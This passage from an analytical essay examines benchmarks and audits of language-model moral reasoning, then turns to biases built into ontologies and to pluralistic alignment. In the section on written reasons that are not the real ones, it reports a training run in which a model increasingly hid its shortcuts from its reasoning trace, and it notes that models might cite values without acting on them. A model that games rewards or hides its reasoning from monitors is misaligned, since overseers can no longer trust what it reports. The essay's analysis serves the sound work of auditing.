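To check the judge, Chiu and colleagues had two experts grade three models' responses to 100 dilemmas. They measured the judge's agreement with the experts by F1 score, which penalizes both wrong "yes" verdicts and missed ones. They calculated it separately for each model and for the two kinds of dilemma, and the lowest score was 76.3%. GPT-5 reached 77.5% as a judge but cost about 80 times as much. Some of these errors will cancel out in an average over hundreds of dilemmas, but an auditor who wants to know whether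 a single response considered a particular point should still read it herself.

The experts were told to keep the criteria neutral between theories, and reviewers were supposed to remove any that many moral philosophers would dispute. But the list for the climb includes a criterion, weighted −3, that penalizes claiming that one option is universally correct. A strict Kantian who thinks that nobody may ever gamble with a sick companion's life would lose about 6 points out of 100 for saying so.

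The experts also came from a narrow range of countries. Twenty-nine of the 53 were from the United States, 9 from the United Kingdom, 6 from Canada, 2 each from India and Australia, and 1 each from Spain, Finland, Mexico, Korea and New Zealand. None came from Africa or China. A second reviewer can correct one person's oversight, but is less likely to notice a concern missing from the tradition in which both trained.

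Chiu and colleagues tested whether the criteria favour particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote essays of about 500 words defending a conclusion chosen at random, and another group defended the opposite conclusion. The first group's best essays scored 0.53 on average and the second group's scored 0.55, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.56). The researchers concluded that the criteria do not favour one line of reasoning over another.

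The random choice makes this test weaker than it seems. Suppose that in each of two dilemmas, an essay that answers yes scores 0.7 and one that answers no scores 0.4. If the first group has to argue yes in one dilemma and no in the other, both groups average 0.55 and the bias disappears from the result. This could matter because the instructions allowed some criteria to name the right answer, mainly in dilemmas where the AI decides. A better test would compare the two essays within each dilemma and check whether their scores differ more than those of two essays that defend the same conclusion.

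### What the models left out

Chiu and colleagues graded the reasoning traces of 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 500 of the dilemmas. On average, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about logical process, such as explaining how one consideration weighs against another. (The article's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, which do not match its figures for the individual models.) Qwen3-235B did best on logical process, satisfying 65.1% of the criteria.

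In each of the five model families with more than one size, a small or medium model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models have to write out more of their steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The models' results in mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not predict their scores, and neither did their popularity with users.

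The traces differed in kind because developers of open models publish the actual text, while companies such as OpenAI usually release only a summary that another process generates. In one dilemma, an AI chess tutor has to decide whether to give its students fewer hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed a criterion because its trace did not include the point that students who rely on the tutor may play worse in tournaments. Much of that trace consists of remarks about evaluating stakeholders and structuring a framework. The model may have missed the point, or the summarizing process may have removed it.

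Another 150 dilemmas tested models on one theory at a time, with 30 dilemmas for each theory. Experts wrote criteria specific to each theory, and the prompt named and defined the theory to use. Average scores were 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism. These scores measure how well a model applies an assigned theory, so they can't show which theory it prefers, although Chiu and colleagues describe the differences as partiality towards certain theories. Some of the difference may also come from harder criteria, since each theory had its own dilemmas and criteria.

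The results are still a reason for caution when using a model to review a decision from several moral points of view. Scores on contractarianism ranged from 27.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 72.2 for Qwen3-235B. If a model gives a weak argument for one theory, that may reflect its grasp of the theory more than the theory's merits.

### Asking models to write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the original test underestimated the models. A good answer does not have to mention everything its writer could think of, and the experts had a different task, since they listed what a good answer should contain. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' instructions and had them write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. The same judge then decided whether each expert criterion made the same point as something in the model's list. The results, weighted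 by importance, include:

| Model | Share of expert criteria captured | Score of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The last model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is very small by current standards. Zhu and Lazar take its 81.2% as evidence that even small models can identify which considerations matter in a dilemma. They think larger models are better at organising those considerations into an answer, which would explain why the small model's own answers scored only 54.4.

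Another explanation is that the test is too easy. The judge only had to find the expert's point in a list of 20 or more, and many criteria fit almost any dilemma. About seven of the 20 expert criteria for the climb, such as weighing at least two values and stating a clear conclusion, would suit most moral problems. A model could match those with no understanding of altitude sickness. It also seems odd that a model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Zhu and Lazar compared the two sides by similarity of wording across all 500 public dilemmas, they found no close match for 46.5% of the experts' concepts, although they warn that this method can miss paraphrases.

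To help decide between the two explanations, the judge could, as a control, compare the experts' criteria for the climb with a list that the small model wrote for the chess tutor. If this mismatched list captured 60%, most of the 81.2% would be general advice about moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar report no such control, so the 81.2% can't yet show that a 3-billion-parameter model understands what is at stake in each case.

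They also counted the criteria that only one side listed, in the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most criteria of their own. They combined the comparison by wording with GPT-5.4's judgment. Across 11 models, 5,748 criteria appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in the experts' list, a ratio of 2.26.

Longer lists explain only part of this. In a random sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote 3,619 criteria and the experts wrote 2,264. GPT-5.4 also had the highest ratio, 4.44, but that result deserves some caution because it was judging its own list. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote almost exactly as many criteria as the experts and still had a ratio of 1.63.

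Almost half of the models' extra criteria concern practical wisdom or framing, such as whether the response suggests actionable steps or connects its reasoning to its conclusion. Without that category, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The experts and the models had similar numbers of extra criteria about consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 and 878 respectively. In a dilemma about whether a journalist should write a flattering article about a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct, only the experts noted that the other members may be blameless, while only GPT-5.4 noted that the journalist is a lifelong fan and may be biased.

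### Rewriting the experts' criteria

The benchmark's instructions required criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 expert criteria for the public dilemmas against this rule and rewrite those that failed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. This process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

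One of the changed criteria, from a dilemma about refusing medication, required the response to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires it to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. The original criterion is narrow, and a thoughtful answer could easily fail it, so Zhu and Lazar are right that failing it reveals little about a model's moral reasoning.

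But the rewritten test may be too generous. On the changed criteria, the scores of the five models Zhu and Lazar examined more closely rose from 52–59% to 94–97%, and a model with 4 billion parameters did almost as well as the strongest. Chiu and colleagues had shown that the original criteria could distinguish good essays from deliberately poor ones, but Zhu and Lazar do not report whether the new criteria can.

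The rule about generality also causes a problem when auditors hold different values. If most good responses to the hospital's decision would discuss waiting times and pain, a criterion about the patient's dignity could fail the rule because only the chaplain would think of it. Removing that criterion would make the audit fairer to models but less useful to the chaplain. An auditor could avoid this by keeping two lists, one of points that any good response should cover and one of points that a particular party wants checked.

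These results don't show how models compare with people. Zhu and Lazar say that nobody has given humans the same task of analysing the dilemmas. The philosophers' essays in the test of opposite conclusions come close, but their scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how the formula counts failures. If failures count as 0, the essays scored 53 and 55 out of 100, well below the models' average of 70.9. If failures count as −1, the same results correspond to about 77, slightly above that average. The essays were also limited to about 500 words.

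### Dividing each step among five theories

A list of criteria shows what reasoning contains, but not how the argument develops. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used the five theories to label each step of a model's reasoning. They gave GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B 1,200 short moral scenarios from three older benchmarks. The prompt asked for four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgment.

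GPT-oss-120b then divided 100 points among the theories at each step. The theory with the most points is the leading one, and Huang and colleagues call the sequence of leading theories a moral reasoning trajectory. For example, if the leading theories over four steps are deontology, deontology, utilitarianism and deontology, the trajectory has two switches in three transitions, a rate of 0.67.

On average, the leading theory switched in 55.4% of transitions for Qwen, 56.7% for Llama and 57.7% for GPT-5. Only 16.4–17.8% of trajectories had the same leading theory throughout. For all three models, utilitarianism had the highest average at the third step.

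One might expect a model to reason better if it kept to a single theory. Huang and colleagues tested this on 100 scenarios with six OpenAI models, varying whether the prompt required separate steps and whether it required one theory. Accuracy means agreement with the benchmark's answer:

| | Free choice of theories | One required theory |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

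Reasoning in separate steps raised scores by 7 points when models could combine theories, but did not help when they had to use one. Huang and colleagues conclude that organised reasoning with several theories improves moral judgment. However, the single-theory figures are averages over all five theories, including ones that may suit a scenario badly. A model that used only the most suitable theory might do as well as one that combined them. The benchmark's answers are also moral judgments, so an auditor who disagrees with them has no reason to prefer the method that reproduces them most often.

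### Whether the reasoning switches or only the labels

If the scorer gives deontology 31 points and utilitarianism 29 at one step, and reverses them at the next, the trajectory records a switch although only two points have moved. The lead was usually larger than that. Within individual steps, the leading theory received 36 points on average, where an even split would give 20, though it received more than half of the points in only 8.1% of steps. Averaging each theory's points across scenarios makes the lead look smaller, with the top theory at each step receiving only about 24 to 29 points, because different theories lead in different scenarios.

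The scorer's labels are not random. If it picked a leading theory by chance at each step, 80% of transitions would be switches and fewer than 1% of trajectories would keep the same theory throughout. When a prompt required one theory, the switching rate fell to 6–8%, so the scorer can detect consistent reasoning, at least when the prompt asks for it.

A model may also hold its judgment less firmly when its reasoning switches between moral theories. Huang and colleagues took 40 trajectories from Llama and Qwen and tried to talk the model out of each judgment in three ways: citing better consequences, appealing to experts, and appealing to emotion. Models changed or modified their judgment in 88.3% of attempts if the trajectory had switched theories and in 68.3% if it had not. The difference is statistically significant if the 120 attempts are treated as independent, but the evidence is weaker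 than that because three attempts on the same trajectory are not independent.

Other results suggest that the findings depend heavily on the labels. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues rescored the steps with a different list of theories (consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract), giving each theory up to 100 points independently of the others. Consequentialism still had the highest average at the third step for every model, which supports the main pattern. But three of the 12 leading labels (four steps for each of three models) changed. GPT-5's average sequence changed from deontology, deontology, utilitarianism, deontology to deontology, virtue ethics, consequentialism, deontology, which has one more switch. The appendix doesn't report a switching rate for individual trajectories with the second list, so the effect on the headline figure is unknown.

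The separate scores also show when a second theory scores nearly as high as the leading one. At GPT-5's third step, consequentialism averaged 76.2 points and deontology 68.1. Many of those steps probably discussed both consequences and duties, so calling them "utilitarian" leaves out the duties.

An audit's results also depend on how it defines each theory. In an early trial, a different scorer used a definition of contractualism that emphasised relationships, empathy and protecting vulnerable people, and contractualism was the leading theory in 35.5% of final steps. In the main study, which used a definition much closer to Scanlon's, it led throughout only 28 of the 621 trajectories that never switched. The comparison is rough because the models and the scorer were partly different, but an auditor who saw only the word "contractualism" in both reports would not know that its definition had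 changed.

### Whether people see the same switches

Three graduate students with some training in ethics checked samples of the labels. Huang and colleagues report that the students' division of points had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the scorer's. This measure is 1 when two sets of points have identical proportions and 0 when no theory gets points in both. Any two fairly even splits have a high similarity, even if they rank the theories differently. Suppose the scorer gives the theories 36, 24, 18, 14 and 8 points. A student who gave every theory 20 points would have a similarity of 0.90, and one who swapped the scorer's first and second choices would have 0.94. The reported figure therefore doesn't show that the students would have named the same leading theory as the scorer.

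The students considered 94.4% of the switches they examined to be logically justified, but the scorer rated nearly all the switches it detected as unjustified. Its average score for justification was only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that average included trajectories without any switch, which automatically received 1. Since those made up about a sixth of the total, the average for trajectories with a switch must have been between about 0.01 and 0.03.

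The students also rated each trajectory's coherence from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 81.2 for trajectories with one leading theory, 81.3 for those that switched and returned, and 81.2 for those with frequent switches. On the 36 trajectories where a comparison is possible, the scorer's averages for these groups were 92.0, 64.7 and 60.4. But the scorer had seen the theory labels and was instructed to lower the rating for switches.

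Readers may not notice switches between theories, or may not mind them, which would explain the students' ratings. A doctor who mentions a patient's rights and then the risk of harm does not usually sound incoherent. Another possible explanation is that the questionnaire was too crude to detect a difference. The students were told to give lower ratings when there were more switches, but they were not shown where the switches were, and only 23 of the 90 ratings followed the guidance. Thirty-five ratings were exactly 80. Huang and colleagues conclude that they can't decide between these explanations.

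The switching rate therefore depends on the prompt, the list of theories and the scorer as well as the model's text. The prompt probably has a large effect. Asking about intentions at the second step invites talk of character, and asking for several perspectives at the third invites a comparison of costs and benefits, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor using such labels could report all the points, count a switch only when the lead is large, and repeat the scoring with another list of theories.

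### Looking for the theories inside the network

Huang and colleagues also used linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting something from a network's internal activity, to test whether that activity contains information about the labels. For Llama and Qwen, they recorded the 8,192 numbers in each of 81 layers at the end of every step. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 350 scenarios to predict how the scorer had divided its points, and kept 75 scenarios for the final test.

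If **h** is the list of numbers in a layer, the probe computes *W***h** + *b*, which gives one number for each theory, and converts these into shares that add up to 1. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring the predicted shares *ŷ* close to the scorer's shares *y*. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *y* log(*y*/*ŷ*)

The error is 0 for a perfect prediction. For example, if the scorer's shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, a probe that predicts 0.2 for every theory has an error of 0.33.

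The best probe for Llama was at layer 63 and had an average error of 0.123. For Qwen it was at layer 17, with an error of 0.137. A baseline that ignores the network and always predicts the average shares for that step, such as more utilitarianism at step three, had errors of 0.159 and 0.165. The probes therefore reduced the error by 22% for Llama and 17% for Qwen. At the final step, the theory the probes ranked first matched the scorer's in about two-thirds of cases.

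The probes therefore found some information in the networks beyond the step's position, but it may be superficial. They learned from the scorer's labels, so they rely on its definitions. A network that has just written the words "harm" and "benefit" will contain traces of those words, which may be enough to predict a high share for utilitarianism. Probes trained on one model and tested on the other did worse than the method that ignores the network, so an auditor would need to train new probes for each model.

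To see whether these patterns affect the answer, Huang and colleagues altered the models' activity as they wrote. In the original runs, trajectories that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate than those that switched, by 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. In the altered runs, the gap grew to 4.0 points for Qwen and disappeared for Llama. Only the altered runs used compressed versions of the models, so compression may have caused part of the difference. The experiment does not show whether a model that writes like a utilitarian reaches its judgment for utilitarian reasons.

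### When the written reasons are not the real ones

A reasoning trace may omit what drove the answer, such as Maria's surname. The criteria and the theory labels both depend on the text of the trace, so neither can detect such an omission. Chiu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the quality of a model's trace and that of its final answer. It was 0.47 when they adjusted for length and 0.21 without the adjustment, and neither was statistically significant.

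Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Rewarding models for meeting moral criteria could cause a similar problem if they learned to mention dignity or fairness without letting either affect their decisions.

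An auditor can test for this by changing the case. If a model writes that the team should turn back because Alex is ill, the auditor can run the dilemma again with Alex healthy and everything else the same. If the model still recommends turning back, and still would with better weather and no deadline, Alex's illness probably didn't decide the answer.

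## How an ontology carries assumptions about the world

An auditor who reruns the climbing dilemma with a healthy Alex still describes the climb in categories that somebody else chose. Critics often claim that no set of categories is neutral. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who builds an ontology has to choose what counts as a thing, which differences matter and which relations to allow.
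2. Facts alone do not settle those choices.
3. People who use the ontology inherit the choices through every inference they draw from it.
4. So every ontology favours some views of the world over others.

The choices built into an ontology do not necessarily favour one view of the world. A railway company, for example, has to choose whether a train that divides halfway is one train or two. Passengers adopt that choice when they read the timetable, but it hardly favours anyone's worldview. Besides identifying such a choice, a critic must show that another reasonable one would change the answer to a question people disagree about. Many ontologies contain choices that would, though probably not all do, and it depends on the question.

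### Eight sources of bias

Keet (2021), in *An Exploration into Cognitive Bias in Ontologies*, identifies eight sources of bias. The last column shows whether builders normally make the choice knowingly, or may make it without noticing that there was one:

| Source | Example | Knowingly? |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | whether abstract things exist | yes |
| Purpose | treating a patient's ventilation as a process, or as a yes-or-no property of the patient | yes |
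| Science | whether a virus is an organism | yes |
| Level of detail | recording a bombed state hospital as a "government building" because there is no narrower class | either |
| Language | French separates a *fleuve*, which reaches the sea, from a *rivière*, which joins another river; English has only "river" | either |
| Society and culture | a shopping ontology in which every business is legally registered, which leaves out informal traders | either |
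| Politics or religion | an index of conduct in war whose categories favoured its authors' side | either |
| Economics | a narrower "normal" range for certain molecules, which made more women eligible for hormone treatment | yes |

Keet uses "bias" broadly, to include differences of perspective that aren't mistakes. If an ontology represents ventilation as a process, a hospital can record when it began and who took part. Representing it as a yes-or-no property makes searches faster but can't record those details. Both descriptions are true, so Keet's list of biases is good evidence that ontology builders make choices, but weaker evidence that those choices do harm. Keet also examined three COVID-19 ontologies and found some form of bias in each.

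Many gaps in an ontology may not be deliberate. The shopping ontology allows payment on delivery only in cash, although traders in areas with many robberies also accept cards. Keet concedes that its builders may have run out of time. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a gap reflects the builders' views or a lack of time, but in either case the ontology excludes the card payments these traders accept.

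### A fifth kind of moral patient

*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) presents Genet, a format for recording the moral theory of a person or company so that a machine can reason on their behalf. One entry lists the theory's moral patients, the things that deserve moral consideration in their own right. Genet offers four kinds: humans, other animals, nature and other sentient beings. Users can select any combination of these but cannot add to them.

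Some philosophical views, as Rautenbach and Keet note, also give moral consideration to intelligent machines. Suppose that somebody therefore proposes robots as a fifth kind. The result depends on two sorts of axiom. A completeness axiom makes the list exhaustive:

MoralPatient ⊑ Human ⊔ OtherAnimal ⊔ Nature ⊔ OtherSentient

Disjointness axioms prevent anything from belonging to two kinds at once. The proposal itself is Robot ⊑ MoralPatient, or "every robot is a moral patient". There are three possibilities:

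| Axioms in the ontology | What follows about robots |
|---|---|
| The list is complete, and robots are disjoint from all four kinds | Robot ⊑ ⊥: there can be no robots |
| The list is complete, but robots may belong to one of the four kinds | every robot is a human, another animal, part of nature or another sentient being |
| The list is not complete | robots are a fifth kind |

With the axioms in the first row, the ontology stays consistent until somebody adds an actual robot. An engineer in a hurry might then remove the contradiction by deleting the proposal, which would settle the moral question for a technical reason.

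Under the axioms in the middle row, if the engineer adds that robots are not humans, animals or part of nature, the reasoner will infer that all robots are sentient, although nobody has argued for that. Someone might think that robots deserve consideration because they are human achievements, like cathedrals, without having an opinion on whether robots feel anything. Rautenbach and Keet mention the view that buildings, art and science have moral value, but a painting doesn't clearly fit any of their four kinds.

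Leaving the list open is the most neutral of the three options, because the reasoner treats the moral status of anything unlisted as unknown. But a program that reports whom a decision harmed will still report harm only to the kinds that somebody entered.

Genet also fixes parts of each theory. Rautenbach and Keet do this to stop users from changing a theory so much that it no longer serves its purpose. In Genet's version of utilitarianism, users cannot change the assumption that only humans are moral patients, although Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that animal suffering counted. If an auditor used Genet to ask whether a factory farm was acceptable on utilitarian grounds, the answer would leave out the animals.

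### Stillbirths, speeding tickets and a riverbank

Three older disputes bear on the claims that facts do not settle which categories to use and that users inherit whatever choice was made. The first concerns the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to compare causes of death. In *The ICD as Information Infrastructure*, Bowker and Star quote an objector who in 1927 called a proposed new definition of stillbirth "unscientific". But doctors could agree on how often a baby had tried to breathe and still disagree about how many attempts made it a live birth. In 1930 the experts compromised on three. American states also differed over how long a pregnancy had to last for its loss to count as a stillbirth. Maryland included all products of conception, while Washington State included only those beyond the seventh month.

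Suppose that 1,000 babies are born in a district and all of them try to breathe. Forty die after at least three attempts, and 10 die after only one or two. If a live birth requires at least three attempts, the district has 40 infant deaths among 990 live births, or about 40 per 1,000. If one attempt is enough, the rate is 50 per 1,000. A minister who compares districts sees only the rate, and under the first rule, parents whose baby died after two attempts have no infant death on record. The researcher Rashid Mushkani uses the term "ontological flattening" for this kind of change, in which a contested meaning becomes a fixed technical category that people treat as neutral.

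Bowker and Star's book *Sorting Things Out* argues that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", in the words of the Social Science Research Council's description of the book. Yet officials could not reconsider every such choice. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations.

Another dispute concerns Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense by entering everyday facts by hand. Copeland's *CYC* (1997) describes the goal as the common-sense knowledge of "a 20th century Westerner". According to one entry, American drivers were unlikely to get a ticket for driving less than 5 miles per hour over the speed limit. The engineers tagged this as "knowledge" rather than "belief". *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) revisits the philosopher Alison Adam's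 1998 criticism of the entry. Adam argued that the risk also depends on the driver's gender, age, race and car, and that the claim seemed uncontroversial only to the mostly white, middle-class men who built Cyc.

The example supports the criticism only weakly, because even if police ticketed 1 in 100 such drivers in one group and 5 in 100 in another, a ticket would be unlikely for both. But the "knowledge" tag matters when a program uses the entry as a premise. If a driver complained of repeated tickets for going 3 miles per hour too fast, the program would treat the complaint as improbable, and an auditor could not tell from the tag that the premise might reflect the experience of one group.

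Cyc's builders did acknowledge their perspective elsewhere, in the label "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Sherron's *Constructing Common Sense* (2000) partly defends the project for this reason. She shares Adam's worry that hidden assumptions could spread stereotypes. But she points out that Cyc can keep conflicting views in separate compartments, called microtheories, and suggests tagging each with its developer so that users can trace conclusions back to the developers. She concedes that Cyc did not yet include multiple perspectives.

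Hand-built collections of facts are less central to AI today, but it still matters whose knowledge they contain. *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* considers how the criticisms of Cyc might apply to Wikidata and similar projects. The same criticisms could also apply to the Wikipedia classes that researchers have used to label neurons.

The third dispute is about maps. Geospatial ontologies classify features of the landscape so that people can combine maps from different sources, and they usually separate water from land. The Eastern Cree of northern Quebec travel by river, and at rapids they carry their canoes along the bank. For them, that part of the bank is the river. Suppose an ontology has these two axioms:

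River ⊑ WaterBody (every river is a body of water)

WaterBody ⊓ LandFeature ⊑ ⊥ (nothing is both a body of water and a land feature)

If someone enters a riverbank as both a river and a land feature, the ontology becomes inconsistent. An engineer can fix this by classifying the bank as land and noting that people carry canoes there. But if a mining company then asks which of its planned roads would cross the river, the answer will omit a road across the canoe route.

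Some geographers argue that universal standards for maps can assimilate Indigenous peoples by forcing their concepts into Western categories. In this case, a separate class for travel routes, which could include both water and land, would solve the technical problem. But the engineer would have to know that the class was needed, and the original data might contain no sign of that.

These cases also show that users do not inherit every assumption "through every inference". For example, someone who looks up the height of a mountain does not depend on the axiom that separates rivers from land. If a conclusion does depend on that axiom, a complete set of justifications would include it, but would not reveal a missing category.

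### Simplification, bias and error

Every ontology leaves things out, so an omission is not necessarily a bias. One test for bias is to restore the missing detail and see whether the answers to relevant questions change. For example, classifying a bombed hospital as a "government building" instead of a "health facility" does not change a count of damaged buildings, but it lowers a count of attacks on hospitals.

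A simplification that changes answers becomes a bias if the changes tend to favour one group or view. The Dirty War Index assesses conduct in war using measures such as the share of deaths that are civilian. According to Keet, it grouped former soldiers with uninvolved people as civilians, although its source distinguished them. If an armed group kills 40 soldiers, 10 former soldiers and 50 other people, counting the former soldiers as civilians raises the civilian share of deaths from 50% to 60%. This may change the comparison with the group's enemies very little if they kill former soldiers at the same rate, but it makes only the first group look worse if its enemies kill none.

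An error is different, because evidence can show that a category or an axiom is wrong. An ontology that listed hydroxychloroquine as an effective treatment for COVID-19 would be wrong, since large trials found no benefit, but no trial could show whether Tom belongs to Maria's household. An auditor can often tell the two apart by asking what evidence would persuade the category's defenders to give it up. If they accept all the facts and still defend it, the dispute is probably about a definition or a value.

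Two biomedical ontologies disagree about whether a virus is an organism. Keet considers the question settled, because viruses do not meet any existing definition of an organism. But the ontologies' builders could agree on everything a virus does and still want different definitions. A builder who adopts a definition that requires cells and then lists viruses as organisms, however, has simply made a mistake.

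### Reality or common sense

Barry Smith and the other designers of BFO think an ontology's terms should stand for kinds of things that really exist, rather than for people's concepts. They take science to be the best guide to what these kinds are and think builders should revise the ontology when science changes.

A strong argument for this realism is that it allows people to correct an ontology using evidence. Suppose two hospitals have different concepts of diabetes. If their ontologies describe only those concepts, both can be accurate and neither needs correcting. If they describe the disease itself, evidence can show that one or both are wrong, and the hospitals have a reason to expect that they can combine their records. Realists can still accept several accurate views of the same thing, as Smith does when a human body is seen as one organism or as a collection of cells.

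DOLCE's categories are intended more modestly, as a commonsense view of the world rather than its ultimate structure.

The two approaches differ over the Caipora, a herder of wild animals in stories from Brazil, who gives hunters access to game but punishes those who take too much. *Southern Ontologies. Reorienting Agendas in Social Ontology*, by Ludwig, Banuoku and colleagues, reports such stories from fishers and teachers in the coastal village of Siribinha.

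A realist using BFO would not include a class of Caiporas, because science has found no such creature. The ontology could still represent the stories, the people who tell them and the customs they follow. A builder using DOLCE could include the Caipora itself as part of the villagers' worldview. The builder would probably classify it as a non-physical social object, which depends on a community for its existence.

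Neither treatment is neutral. Someone who fears the Caipora does not think its existence depends on the village. The realist's version records the villagers' account of the forest as belief and the biologist's as fact, which is justified if the question is which animals live there, but less helpful for understanding why people refuse to hunt on certain days. DOLCE gives the Caipora a place, but the builder has to decide whose common sense to describe, and villagers may not share the distinction between physical and social objects.

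Ludwig and colleagues recommend asking what the Caipora does, because they think asking what it represents misses the point. Among other things, it discourages people from overhunting, mistreating animals and damaging mangroves. An auditor reviewing a program that sets hunting quotas could record rules against these practices in either ontology without deciding whether the Caipora exists.

Realism helps most where science has an answer, but no science determines what a household is. A realist could say that household membership exists because laws create it, so Tom is a member under one regulation and not under another. That would describe both regulations accurately, but the benefits office would still have to choose one. Similarly, Keet expects competing economic theories, such as capitalism and socialism, to produce different ontologies.

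### How far pluralism goes

Ontological pluralism is the view that the same things can be sorted into several systems of categories, none of which is the only correct one. Ludwig and colleagues defend two versions. Representational pluralism holds that people classify things for different purposes, so no classification is best for every purpose. Relational pluralism adds that an ontology can be a way of living with things and recognising duties towards them.

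Their evidence for representational pluralism comes from three communities where they worked. In Siribinha, they showed 45 people, about 9% of the village, sets of three photographs of fish or birds and asked which ones went together. Some of the villagers' categories of fish matched those of biologists exactly. In other cases the villagers drew finer distinctions, recognising two kinds of snook, an important catch, where biologists recognise one species. Some of their distinctions were coarser, with two kinds of sandpiper where biologists count 11 species.

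Farmers in Coração de Maria, also in Brazil, classify certain sap-sucking insects as fungi. The females stay in one place, do not look like insects and damage crops much as a fungus does. In Koro, a village in Ghana, Dagara people distinguish "seeds for life", such as sorghum and millet, from "seeds for commerce", such as maize and rice. Botanists do not make this distinction, but only the seeds for life have a role in rituals. A family that cannot display sorghum at a funeral faces ridicule. The rituals also give people a reason to keep planting local varieties. If an agricultural ontology compared crops only by yield and price, a system using it might recommend replacing sorghum with maize without accounting for the harm to the village's rituals and the loss of local varieties.

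Ludwig and colleagues argue that biologists draw species boundaries differently for different kinds of research, so science has no single classification of living things to serve as the standard for everyone else. This is a good argument against dismissing the fishers' categories as ignorance, but it does not show that every classification is equally good for a given purpose. If the question is which organisms share an ancestor, the farmers' "fungi" are insects, whatever anybody's interests are. Ludwig and colleagues accept that the difference would matter to a farmer choosing between a pesticide and a fungicide.

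A realist can accept most of this. The insects really do share an ancestor with other insects and resemble fungi in how they attack a plant. An ontology could have one class for each grouping and put the same organism in both. This creates a contradiction only if both groups use the word "fungus" and a builder treats it as one class. So representational pluralism supports the claim that builders choose which differences matter, but it also suggests that facts and a stated purpose can together settle many of those choices.

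Relational pluralism is a harder challenge because adding another class may not be enough. The Whanganui Iwi, a Māori people in New Zealand, regard the Whanganui River as a living whole to which they have ancestral ties. The river has provided for them, so they have duties towards it. In 2017 New Zealand law recognised the river as a legal person. Genet could list the river under "nature", as something that deserves consideration, but that entry would not include the kinship or its particular duties. An auditor might then find that a water company had considered the river's interests, while the Iwi complained that the company had treated a relative badly.

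One objection to the idea that such differences make shared categories impossible comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that people can identify a difference between two ways of thinking only if they can already translate much of one into the other. The photographs from Siribinha also suggest that categories can be shared, since the villagers' categories partly overlapped with those of biologists. Anthropologists can answer that translating sentences is not enough, because ways of thinking also depend on practices. A visitor may understand the statement that the river is an ancestor without knowing how to treat it as one. That is a fair reply, but even so, the visitor and the iwi can refer to the same river.

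The anthropologist David Graeber, among others, objected that talk of many realities or worlds is obscure. It can also make mistakes impossible to identify. If each community has its own reality, nobody outside a community can say that its claims about the river are false, and the Iwi could not say that the water company was wrong either. Pluralists can avoid this problem by claiming only that one world can be divided up in several useful ways. But a community that believes the river is literally an ancestor may feel that this treats its belief as merely useful.

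Members of a community also disagree with each other. Among the Eastern Cree, different generations may classify the landscape differently. An ontology labelled "Cree" could therefore favour the views of the people the researchers happened to interview, just as Cyc favoured those of its builders. Some scholars conclude that outsiders should not formalise Indigenous knowledge at all, because any attempt will alter it. Others reply that leaving it out may do as much damage, because road planners will use whatever map they have, even if it lacks this knowledge.

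## Diverse answers produced from fixed categories

A chatbot at Maria's benefits office could discuss her claim from several points of view, giving a taxpayer's reasons for strict rules, a tenant's reasons for lenient ones and a charity's reasons for making an exception. But if every answer starts from a household income of 2,100, the answers reflect three sets of values and only one idea of a household. Maria thinks of Tom only as her lodger, so none of the three viewpoints would be hers.

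### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed three definitions of a pluralistic model. The last column applies them to Maria's claim:

| Kind | A model is pluralistic if | Asked whether to refuse Maria, it would |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | its response contains every reasonable answer | give the case for refusing and the case for paying |
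| Steerable | its response follows from the perspective it is told to take | argue as the charity would, if told to |
| Distributional | it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | say "refuse" 60% of the time if 60% of residents would |

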